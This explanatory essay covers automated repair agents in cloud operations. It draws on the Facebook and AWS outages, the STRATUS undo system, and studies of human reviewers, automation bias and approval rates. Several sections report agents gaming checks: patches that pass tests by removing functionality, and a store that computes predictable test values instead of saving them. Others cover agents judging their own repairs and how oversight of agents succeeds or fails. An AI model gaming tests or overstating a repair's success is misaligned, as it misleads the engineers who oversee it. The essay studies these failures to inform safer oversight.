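On 23 September 2010, an automated repair left Facebook down or unreachable for many users for about two and a half hours, its worst outage in more than four years. Facebook (2010) explains that its programs kept copies of configuration settings in a cache, a fast temporary store. When a program found an invalid setting in the cache, it fetched a fresh copy from the permanent store, a cluster of databases.

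This repair works when the cached copy is wrong and the permanent copy is right. That day, Facebook changed the permanent copy of one setting to a value that its programs interpreted as invalid. Every program that used the setting tried to repair it at the same time by querying the databases. Fetching the value again could not help because the databases kept returning the same value that the programs had rejected. Hundreds of thousands of queries a second soon overwhelmed the cluster.

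Then a second misdiagnosis made the failure worse. When an overloaded database returned an error, the programs treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the setting from the cache, which led to more queries. The queries continued even after Facebook's engineers corrected the original problem, because the databases were still returning errors that caused more deletions. To break the loop, the engineers had to stop all traffic to the cluster, which meant turning off the site. They let users back in slowly once the databases had recovered.

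The repair used few resources, and a single program could have repeated it all day without much harm. It was dangerous because the permission to make it set no effective limit on how many programs could try at once. A limit like Autopilot's would have left the setting invalid but might have kept the databases running.

An agent can make the same mistake whenever it judges a system by comparing it with reference data, such as a list of the servers that should exist. If the list is wrong, the agent may change a healthy system to match it. Attackers who can alter the monitoring data an agent reads may also be able to trigger a harmful repair.

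### Metastable failure

Facebook's outage was a metastable failure, in which a system's own response to the failure keeps it overloaded, and therefore broken, after the original cause is gone.

Suppose the checkout service's database can answer 1,000 queries a second and normally receives 600. It stops for one minute, and every customer whose query failed keeps retrying. When it comes back, 36,000 queries are waiting. At full speed it can answer 400 more queries a second than it normally receives, so it would clear the queue in 90 seconds.

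But an overloaded database often spends time on queries whose senders have already given up and resent them. If this cuts its useful output to 500 queries a second, the queue grows by 100 every second, and the database never catches up, even though it has no fault. If engineers block new customers, the database clears the 36,000 queries in 72 seconds and can then handle normal traffic again.

A repair agent could easily make the overload worse. Because the database is slow and returning errors, the agent may conclude that it is faulty and restart it. If the restart takes a minute, another 36,000 queries join the queue. The database then looks just as unhealthy as before, so the agent may restart it again. The right repair is to reduce the load, but the agent may reject this because it means turning paying customers away.

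### Amazon's October 2025 outage

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on, disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia for about fourteen and a half hours. The failure began when two automated programs acted on out-of-date information.

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name into a network address. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan that lists which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. This lets the service add capacity and route around failed hardware without waiting for a person. The three copies work independently, so that one can continue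 if another fails. With two of them labelled A and B, the failure went as follows:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and started applying it. Unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
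4. Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

Enactor A's information was correct when A checked it but out of date by the time A applied its plan. Applying a plan was routine, and so was Enactor B's clean-up, but the software let B delete a plan without confirming that it was out of use. Either a second check immediately before A's update or a ban on deleting active plans would have prevented the empty record.

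The automation could not repair the damage because deleting the active plan had left the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another. Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the outage began.

Language-model agents also leave a gap between checking a system and acting on it. An agent may spend several minutes gathering evidence and then wait for a person to approve its plan, while on-call engineers or other agents change the system. If an engineer has already rolled back the checkout release, an agent that follows an approved instruction to return to "the previous version" might remove a second, healthy release. The agent therefore has to check the system again just before it acts, even when a person has approved its plan.

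### Faults that outlasted the first repair

The outage continued for almost twelve hours after engineers restored the DNS records. The first fault had caused others, and each needed its own repair.

EC2 rents virtual servers to customers and runs them on physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was down, leases expired across the region. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on physical servers whose leases had expired.

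When DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Amazon Web Services calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the retries kept the program overloaded even though DynamoDB was working again.

The engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several mitigations. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected computers that ran the management program. The restarts helped by emptying the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every physical server had a lease. A restart was the right repair here because it removed waiting work. The overloaded database in the other example shows much the same symptom, but restarting it adds waiting work and makes the failure worse.

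The recovery then overloaded a third system, which sends network settings to new virtual servers. That system had a backlog from the night, so the servers EC2 started had no working network connection until 10:36 a.m.

An agent that treated the outage as a single fault might have repaired DNS at 2:25 a.m., seen DynamoDB recover and closed the incident too early. Amazon's engineers evidently kept working on the other faults. But their account shows that an empty DNS record for DynamoDB could be the correct diagnosis of the original cause and still be the wrong basis for a repair two hours later.

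### Healthy servers removed from service

The missing network settings also made the automated health checks on load balancers unreliable. The checking system had put new servers to use before their settings arrived, so checks sometimes failed even when the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. Nodes dropped out of service after a failed check and returned after the next successful one. This switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed more checks and triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity.

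Other automated repairs went wrong that morning for related reasons.

| Service | Symptom | Automated response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancers | Failed health checks | Removed healthy capacity | Connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small |
| Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | The same failed checks | Shut down some of its own servers | Too few servers, while EC2 was still struggling to start new ones |
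| Redshift, which stores data for analysis | Expired credentials | Started replacing the computers involved | Databases unable to answer queries while they waited for replacements |

Replacing a suspect server normally does little harm, even if the server is healthy, because a new one starts within minutes. That morning EC2 could not reliably supply new servers, so each false alarm could remove capacity that EC2 could not replace. Redshift's response was also disproportionate because the computers had expired credentials and no reported hardware fault. The last affected Redshift databases came back at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

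AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. But the checking system responded with invalid data, which the Support Center accepted, so it blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases. Facebook's programs had made the opposite mistake by treating a failure to respond as data.

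Engineers ended the load balancer errors at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect, as Facebook had done with its configuration repairs in 2010. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during failover. The limit would help even if the health checks were wrong again, because the automation would remove fewer healthy servers.

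People can stop a harmful repair only if their own tools still work. When DynamoDB failed at Amazon, some of the engineers' tools failed with it. Engineers had to restore those tools with temporary mitigations, which were in place by 1:15 a.m., before they could continue the recovery. If a company keeps the off switch for its repair agent on the system the agent repairs, the switch could fail along with the system.

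## Checking whether a repair worked

After a repair, the agent has to decide whether the fault is gone. It usually does this with the same monitoring data and language model it used for the original diagnosis, so it can repeat the same mistakes. For example, an agent that restarted a healthy checkout service because of a broken monitor will check the same monitor afterwards and conclude that the restart failed.

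A wrong diagnosis can also lead the agent to check the wrong thing. An agent that blames errors on a memory leak and restarts the system will probably check memory use afterward and find that it has dropped. But memory use drops after any restart, so this isn't evidence that a leak caused the errors.

The less often an agent's repairs work, the less an engineer can trust a passed check. Suppose a check passes 95% of the repairs that worked and 40% of those that didn't. If 60 of the agent's 100 repairs worked, the check passes 57 of them and 16 of the 40 that failed, so 22% of the passes are wrong. If only 20 worked, it passes 19 of them and 32 of the 80 that failed, so 63% of the passes are wrong.

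### Four claims about a repair

When an agent reports that a repair worked, it may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | How to check it at the checkout service | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The alert has cleared | Read the alert's status | The alert counts failed payments but not payments of the wrong amount |
| Customers are being served | Place test orders | The test card works, but another type of card fails |
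| The cause is gone | Watch memory use over time | A slow leak looks like normal variation |
| Nothing else broke | Compare other services and the stored orders with how they were before | The damage appears only when staff run the monthly accounts |

A restart that frees leaked memory makes the first two claims true, but not the third. That is acceptable for a mitigation, provided someone records that the leak still needs fixing. The agent may mistake a cleared alert for proof that the cause is gone.

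For example, the leak might fill the checkout service's 6 gigabytes of spare memory in an hour. The agent restarts the service, waits five minutes, sees that the alert has cleared and closes the incident. Fifty-five minutes later, the memory is full and customers are again unable to pay. At the five-minute check, the leak had taken only half a gigabyte, which a healthy program might also use while loading data at startup. If startup takes ten minutes, the agent could compare memory use 10 and 20 minutes after the restart. Memory use would stay about level in a healthy service but grow by a gigabyte in the leaking one. The longer check wouldn't harm customers, because they can still pay during it.

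Checking too early can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose an alert stays on while more than 5% of requests from the past half-hour have failed. Five minutes after a successful restart, most of that half-hour still falls within the outage. An agent that relies on the alert then spends ten minutes rolling back the release, waits another five, and finds the alert still on. It starts restoring the database 20 minutes after the fault ended. Google's AI Operator waits a set period, which can be too short for either reason.

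Using several checks helps because each one misses different things. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system for cloud services that stops only when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and the service's components are healthy. In one test, someone had configured a service to run the wrong program. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. The repair system kept investigating, found the wrong program and corrected the setting. In the next check, all 120 requests succeeded. An agent that looked only at whether the components were healthy would have stopped at the first check.

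These three checks cover the first two claims and part of the fourth. None of them tests whether the cause is gone.

### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

STRATUS uses its checks to decide whether to keep a repair or reverse it. It divides the work among four agents built on language models, and an ordinary program decides which one runs next. A repair goes through these steps:

1. The detection agent looks for a failure and records how bad it is.
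2. The diagnosis agent locates the fault and proposes a cause. Like the detection agent, it can only read.
3. The mitigation agent plans a repair. STRATUS records the current state, and the agent runs up to 20 commands.
4. STRATUS compares the severity of the failure before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines, and a total outage counts as infinite.
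5. If severity has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.
6. If the fault remains, STRATUS tries another plan, up to nine more times.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression. Reading the system's state doesn't change it, and STRATUS reverses any set of commands that leaves severity higher than before. A repair attempt therefore never ends with the system in a worse state than the original failure, by STRATUS's measure of severity.

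The property limits lasting damage but allows a temporary outage, because severity may still rise during the attempt. In one example, moving work off a computer raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a bad version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15. Chen and colleagues call the intermediate states hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers still experience them.

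### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the repair tasks in AIOpsLab and ITBench. They also tested a version that retried without undoing the last attempt and one that tried only once.

| Version | AIOpsLab tasks repaired (of 13) | ITBench tasks repaired (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |

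The best competing agent using the same model solved 6 of the 13 AIOpsLab tasks. The ability to undo repairs accounted for most of the difference on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair tends to leave the system harder to fix, so a second attempt from that state rarely succeeds.

Undo did not change the number of repairs on ITBench, because STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting components. The program that injected the faults did not recognise a restarted component as its target, so the fault disappeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work for a persistent fault such as a bad setting or broken hardware. Repairs on ITBench are also scored mainly by whether alerts are absent immediately afterwards, so a restart that would fail an hour later can get full marks. STRATUS's score of 9 out of 18 is therefore weak evidence that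 it can remove the causes of faults.

The retries also took time. STRATUS needed an average of 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab repair task, compared with under 4 minutes for the best competing agent. In a real outage, customers would wait through every failed attempt.

### When undo is sound

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The first is that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents but cannot coordinate several agents that write at once. Its internal lock also would not stop an on-call engineer from making changes. If the engineer corrected a setting while the mitigation agent was working, a later undo could restore the old value, much as Amazon's delayed program overwrote a newer DNS plan with an old one.

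The second assumption is that undo restores the recorded state exactly. Unlike the compensation software RAC, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Undo works well for settings in Kubernetes, which keeps a description of the state each component should be in, because STRATUS can record the old description and reapply it. But reapplying the checkout service's old settings does not refund a customer whom the service charged twice in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems, and that their filter may miss some destructive commands.

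The third assumption is that each attempt runs a limited number of commands, and STRATUS sets the limit at 20. The limit is easy to enforce, but a single command can do as much harm as 20.

Retrying can itself cause problems when the agent does not know whether the first attempt took effect. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults partway through a task, gives the example of a payment command that returns an error even though the charge may have gone through. An agent that repeats the command can bill the customer twice, so it has to check whether the charge exists before retrying.

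Even with perfect undo, STRATUS reverses only the damage that raises its measure of severity. If its filter let through a restore that stopped the errors but wiped out a day of orders, the alerts would clear and every machine would be healthy. Severity would fall, so STRATUS would keep the result.

Yang and colleagues, who built the rival system AOI, criticise STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. They report that it attempted repairs too early, which corrupted the system and caused further failures. The criticism fits the mitigation agent, which both plans and carries out repairs, better than the diagnosis agent, which cannot change anything. With the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 7 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair tasks and STRATUS solved 3. This supports the criticism, although the two systems also differ in other ways. If early repairs did leave lasting corruption, either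 the undo was incomplete or the severity measure missed the damage, but Yang and colleagues do not say which.

Neither system has published results from a live service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, compares the no-regression property to a rollback mechanism and finds that most evidence for such practices comes from code repositories and test systems.

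### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The usual check for a patch is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare the results with what the developers expect. Tests cover only some of the situations in which the code will run, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong.

GenProg, an early repair program, deleted, copied and swapped lines of code until the tests passed. In 2012 its developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found patches that actually passed the tests for only 18 bugs, and correct patches for only 2. Part of the problem was that some test scripts checked whether a program had exited normally and ignored its output. Most of the patches just removed functionality.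 Qi and colleagues then wrote a program that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

Language models write far better patches, but a patch can still pass the tests and be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects. Of these patches, 7.8% were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' full test suite. Among the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix. A difference isn't always a mistake, and on inspection Wang and colleagues judged 28.6% of the differing patches certainly wrong.

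METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench. Some of the rejected patches fix the bug but are badly written, so the figure is not an error rate.

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied 50 bugs in Google's code that were reported by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for faults such as misuse of memory. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it. An agent's patch that passed this test had, on average, only a 50% chance of being right when compared with the human fix. One common kind of bug was a data race, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. A patch can stop the race and pass the test by making one part wait for the other,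 but Cambronero and colleagues suggest that developers may reject it if it makes the program wait too much.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, separate three reasons why a check can accept bad software. Each could affect a patch for the checkout service's memory leak:

- **Evaluation gap:** The tests miss a case that the written requirements cover. The patch stops the leak for card payments, but the tests never try gift vouchers.
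- **Requirement gap:** The requirements leave out something people want. The patch saves memory by emptying shopping baskets after ten minutes, and nobody had written down that baskets should last longer.
- **Model gap:** The test conditions differ from real ones. The simulated customers all pay within a minute, so no basket ever reaches the ten-minute limit.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a real example that involves both of the last two gaps. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times as fast, and the result passed every correctness test. However, the test values were predictable, so the agent's program calculated each one on request instead of storing it. The requirements did not state that the program must store values, because that seemed too obvious to write down.

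More tests, or a mathematical proof, can close the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can be certain of having closed the other two. People often discover what they want only when they see software do something else, and conditions change after the test. They propose using failures in service to revise the requirements and tests before an agent tries again. For the checkout service, complaints about lost baskets would lead to a new requirement and to tests with simulated customers who shop more slowly. This improves the next patch, but only after some customers have lost their baskets.

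### Withholding doubtful patches from reviewers

A developer who has to read many bad patches loses time and may stop trusting the good ones. Cambronero and colleagues therefore added two filters to Google's repair agent. The first, abstention, uses only the bug report to estimate the agent's chance of success before the agent starts. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt a repair. The second, validation, rejects finished patches that fail to build or that break existing tests, then uses a language model to judge the rest and give each a confidence score.

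They tried the filters on 174 bugs reported by people, with 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that the agent had not seen. Cambronero and colleagues had found that passing such a test closely matches correctness for bugs of this kind at Google.

| Filter | Bugs left | Average chance that a patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
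| Abstention, and the model judges the patch correct | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention, and the patch's score is in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
| Abstention, and the patch's score is in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

At the strictest setting, a developer would see patches for 12 of the 174 bugs, and nearly half of those patches would still fail. The filters help reviewers use their time better but are far from good enough to replace them.

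Abstention also drops bugs that the agent could have fixed. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs in at least one of its 20 attempts, and the published percentages imply that abstention kept about 17 of these and dropped the other 30. If the agent abstains on an ordinary bug, a developer fixes it by hand. During an outage, abstaining means escalating to an on-call engineer while customers wait, so the best threshold would probably be lower.

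Validation helped more with some kinds of bug than with others. For 198 crashes caused by a program trying to use a missing value, keeping only the top tenth of patches raised the share that people accepted from 38% to 62%. Validation helped less with the sanitizer bugs, where every patch had already passed a test that reproduced the fault. Once the obviously bad patches are gone, the remaining mistakes are harder for a language model to detect. The strictest filter raised the chance of a correct sanitizer patch from 50% to 62%, but for data races it did no better than the test alone.

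A set of four sanitizer patches that passed the reproduction test had a 74% chance of including at least one correct patch. But a developer shown the four still has to work out which one, if any, is correct, so a person does the verification instead of the software.

### Whether an agent may judge its own repair

In Google's experiment on the reported bugs, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the patches and judged them. Cambronero and colleagues compared two versions of the judge. One read the bug report and the full record of the repair attempt, including the agent's reasoning. The other read the bug report, the patch, the test results and a description of what a correct fix should look like, which the model had written without seeing the patch.

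The judge that read the full record accepted 64% of the wrong patches, and the other accepted 28%. The agent's reasoning may have swayed the first judge, and Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch makes a judge too ready to accept it. But the second judge also had the description of a correct fix, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The difference nearly vanished when they used confidence scores instead of yes-or-no answers and kept only the top quarter of patches, with the two judges accepting 15% and 13% of the wrong ones.

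Even the second judge was not independent of the repair agent. The model wrote its description of a correct fix after reading the original versions of the files the agent had changed. If the agent had blamed the payment code for a fault in the basket code, the description would have been based on the payment code too.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five judges independently missed a fault 20% of the time, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If all five relied on the same faulty description, they could all miss the same fault 20% of the time. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about teams of reviewing agents that share incomplete requirements. Five agents that read the same requirements for the checkout patch would all accept the ten-minute baskets.

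An agent that misunderstands a bug and writes both the patch and its tests can build the misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass. A company can reduce this risk by having a second agent write the tests from the bug report, without seeing the patch, and by denying the first agent permission to edit them. Two agents built on the same model may still misread an ambiguous report in the same way. A test that reproduces the original failure is stronger evidence, because it must fail on the old code before anyone uses it to judge the patch.

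For running services, the agent can rely on measurements that don't depend on its own account of the repair. For example, STRATUS counted 115 failed requests, and the count would have been the same however convincing its diagnosis was. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that in Google's nightly tests, a language model grades the investigation, but ordinary software grades the final mitigation. Software can do this because the test incidents are over and what fixed them is on record. A live incident has no such record, so the agent has to rely on checks that someone chose before anyone knew what would go wrong.

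## What human reviewers catch and miss

To decide whether to approve an agent's repair, an engineer has to diagnose the problem again. For example, the engineer can't tell whether restarting a checkout service is the right fix without judging what is wrong with it. The engineer usually has less time for this than the agent had, and often sees only the agent's summary of the evidence.

A reviewer's diagnosis adds most when it draws on different evidence from the agent's. Suppose a broken monitor leads the agent to conclude that the order database is corrupted. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary sees the same false reading and will probably agree, but one who places a test order will find that checkout works.

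People can also count shared evidence twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose an error log makes a corrupted database four times as likely as a faulty release, and the agent blames the database. If the reviewer reads the same log and treats the agent's conclusion as separate evidence of equal strength, the reviewer will put the odds at 16 to 1 and be 94% sure the database is at fault, when the log supports only 80%.

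*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that such overlap helps explain why studies of AI assistance disagree, and that a more capable AI can make a human-AI team less accurate. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which such teams did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

### Catch rate, wrongful rejection and delay

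The value of a review depends on the share of wrong repairs the reviewer stops (the catch rate), the share of correct repairs the reviewer stops (the wrongful rejection rate), and the time a repair waits for a decision (the delay). Customers wait through the delay whether or not the repair is correct.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 repairs, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who catches 50% of wrong repairs, rejects 5% of right ones and delays each repair by 6 minutes will stop 10 of the 20 wrong repairs and 4 of the 80 right ones. The share of executed repairs that are wrong falls from 20% to about 12%, but the review adds 10 hours of waiting. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 10 wrong repairs it stopped would have done.

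A catch rate means little without the other two quantities. A reviewer who rejected every repair would catch all the wrong ones but would also block the correct ones, so the service would stay down.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People with this bias may overlook problems that the system fails to flag, or act on its wrong advice. For example, an on-call engineer might miss a slow memory leak because no alert has fired, or approve a database restore on the agent's recommendation despite having just seen orders go through, a sign that the database is working.

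Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

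In an experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people but labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy whichever label it had. Reminding reviewers that a diagnosis comes from software may therefore do little to protect them from its errors.

Legal reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which had people check whether cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and its right advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. They did better possibly because a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents, while someone reading a mammogram has nothing else to compare their judgment to. Approving a repair could resemble either task, depending on whether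 the engineer can look at the evidence.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Concern about people who supervise automation is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the remaining human work harder. Her argument has five main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
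2. Skill and knowledge fade without use. People also learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens.
3. Good decisions need an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form one.
4. Nobody can watch for rare events for long. Even a highly motivated person loses effective visual attention after about half an hour if very little happens.
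5. Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator has no superior standard by which to check its decisions.

Operators of automated systems have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. This demands more skill than normal operation, and it comes after a long period with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

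Situation awareness is psychologists' usual term for understanding what state a system is in and where it is heading. An engineer who wakes at 3 a.m. to an approval request starts without it. If the agent has been handling the incident for 20 minutes, the engineer must either spend time catching up or judge the repair from its summary.

The fourth and fifth premises apply less well to repair agents. An approval request comes with a notification, so nobody has to watch a screen for it. Checking a diagnosis can also be much easier than finding it. An engineer who would have needed an hour to discover an expired security certificate can confirm the expiry date in a minute.

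Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. An agent does this when it restarts a leaking service more and more often. She doubted that making operators keep a log would force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Reviewing code that looks right

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same gap between activity and attention in an experiment on coding agents. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them but contained a silent defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

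Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Most of the misses came from people who had made some effort to check.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to spot the mistake in the code, or enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero.

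A reviewer who only has to reject a patch could also have stopped the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix, which would raise the catch rate to 45%. The fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so neither the overall fix rate nor the 45% catch rate is a general estimate for code review.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked for a second reviewer only when the first felt unsure would have let most of these defects through.

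Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so this is only weak evidence that a single success can restore unwarranted trust.

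In the second round, after participants had seen their results from the first, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks exposed the defect, and they understood the results of those checks better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, but it still suggests that a company should tell reviewers which of their past approvals were wrong.

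AI-written reviews may not help human reviewers find serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time.

People and AI reviewers also notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares their comments on instruction files for coding agents. About 24.6% of the human comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of the AI comments. Formatting accounted for 2.8% of the human comments and 19.0% of the AI comments. When three AI reviewers later examined the same changes with access to the full repository, the best one raised only 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This test counted only concerns that people had raised, so it cannot show what they missed.

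In practice, reviewers seem to be giving each change less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per line of changed code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI pull requests and 46% for the others. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the decline does not prove that reviewers have become careless.

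Even developers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that some developers treated test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct, which is risky because so many wrong patches pass their tests.

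### What approval rates show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

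A high approval rate alone does not show fatigue. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. One rejects exactly those 30, while the other rejects 30 at random and catches about one of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans may be easier to judge than single commands, and users see fewer of them. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure does not measure what share of flawed plans they catch.

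Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so a study funded by Anthropic planted them. It had 1,053 professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated check behind Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

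The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but the drop could also occur because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth request more often. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

The testers would have added little as a second check behind the software. They caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the software allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that got past the software were evidently harder for people to catch too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the protection from using both.

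A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that AI reviewers miss nearly everything people raise about instruction files. Software can often recognise a dangerous command from the command itself and the user's request. But to notice that a repair plan fails to copy the day's orders before a restore, a reviewer has to think of a step the plan doesn't mention.

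Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in these comparisons, and the testers had nothing at risk. An on-call engineer sees far fewer requests and has a stake in the system, but a mistaken repair usually looks more reasonable than a "clearly dangerous" command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice relies on careful reviewers catching far more than the testers did, and the study did not test careful reviewers separately.

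### Engineers with a wrong diagnosis

None of these experiments covers incident response, where a reviewer has to judge a repair while customers wait. The closest is Google's A/B test of AI-written hypotheses in real incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong hypotheses, so the test doesn't show how often reviewers caught the wrong ones.

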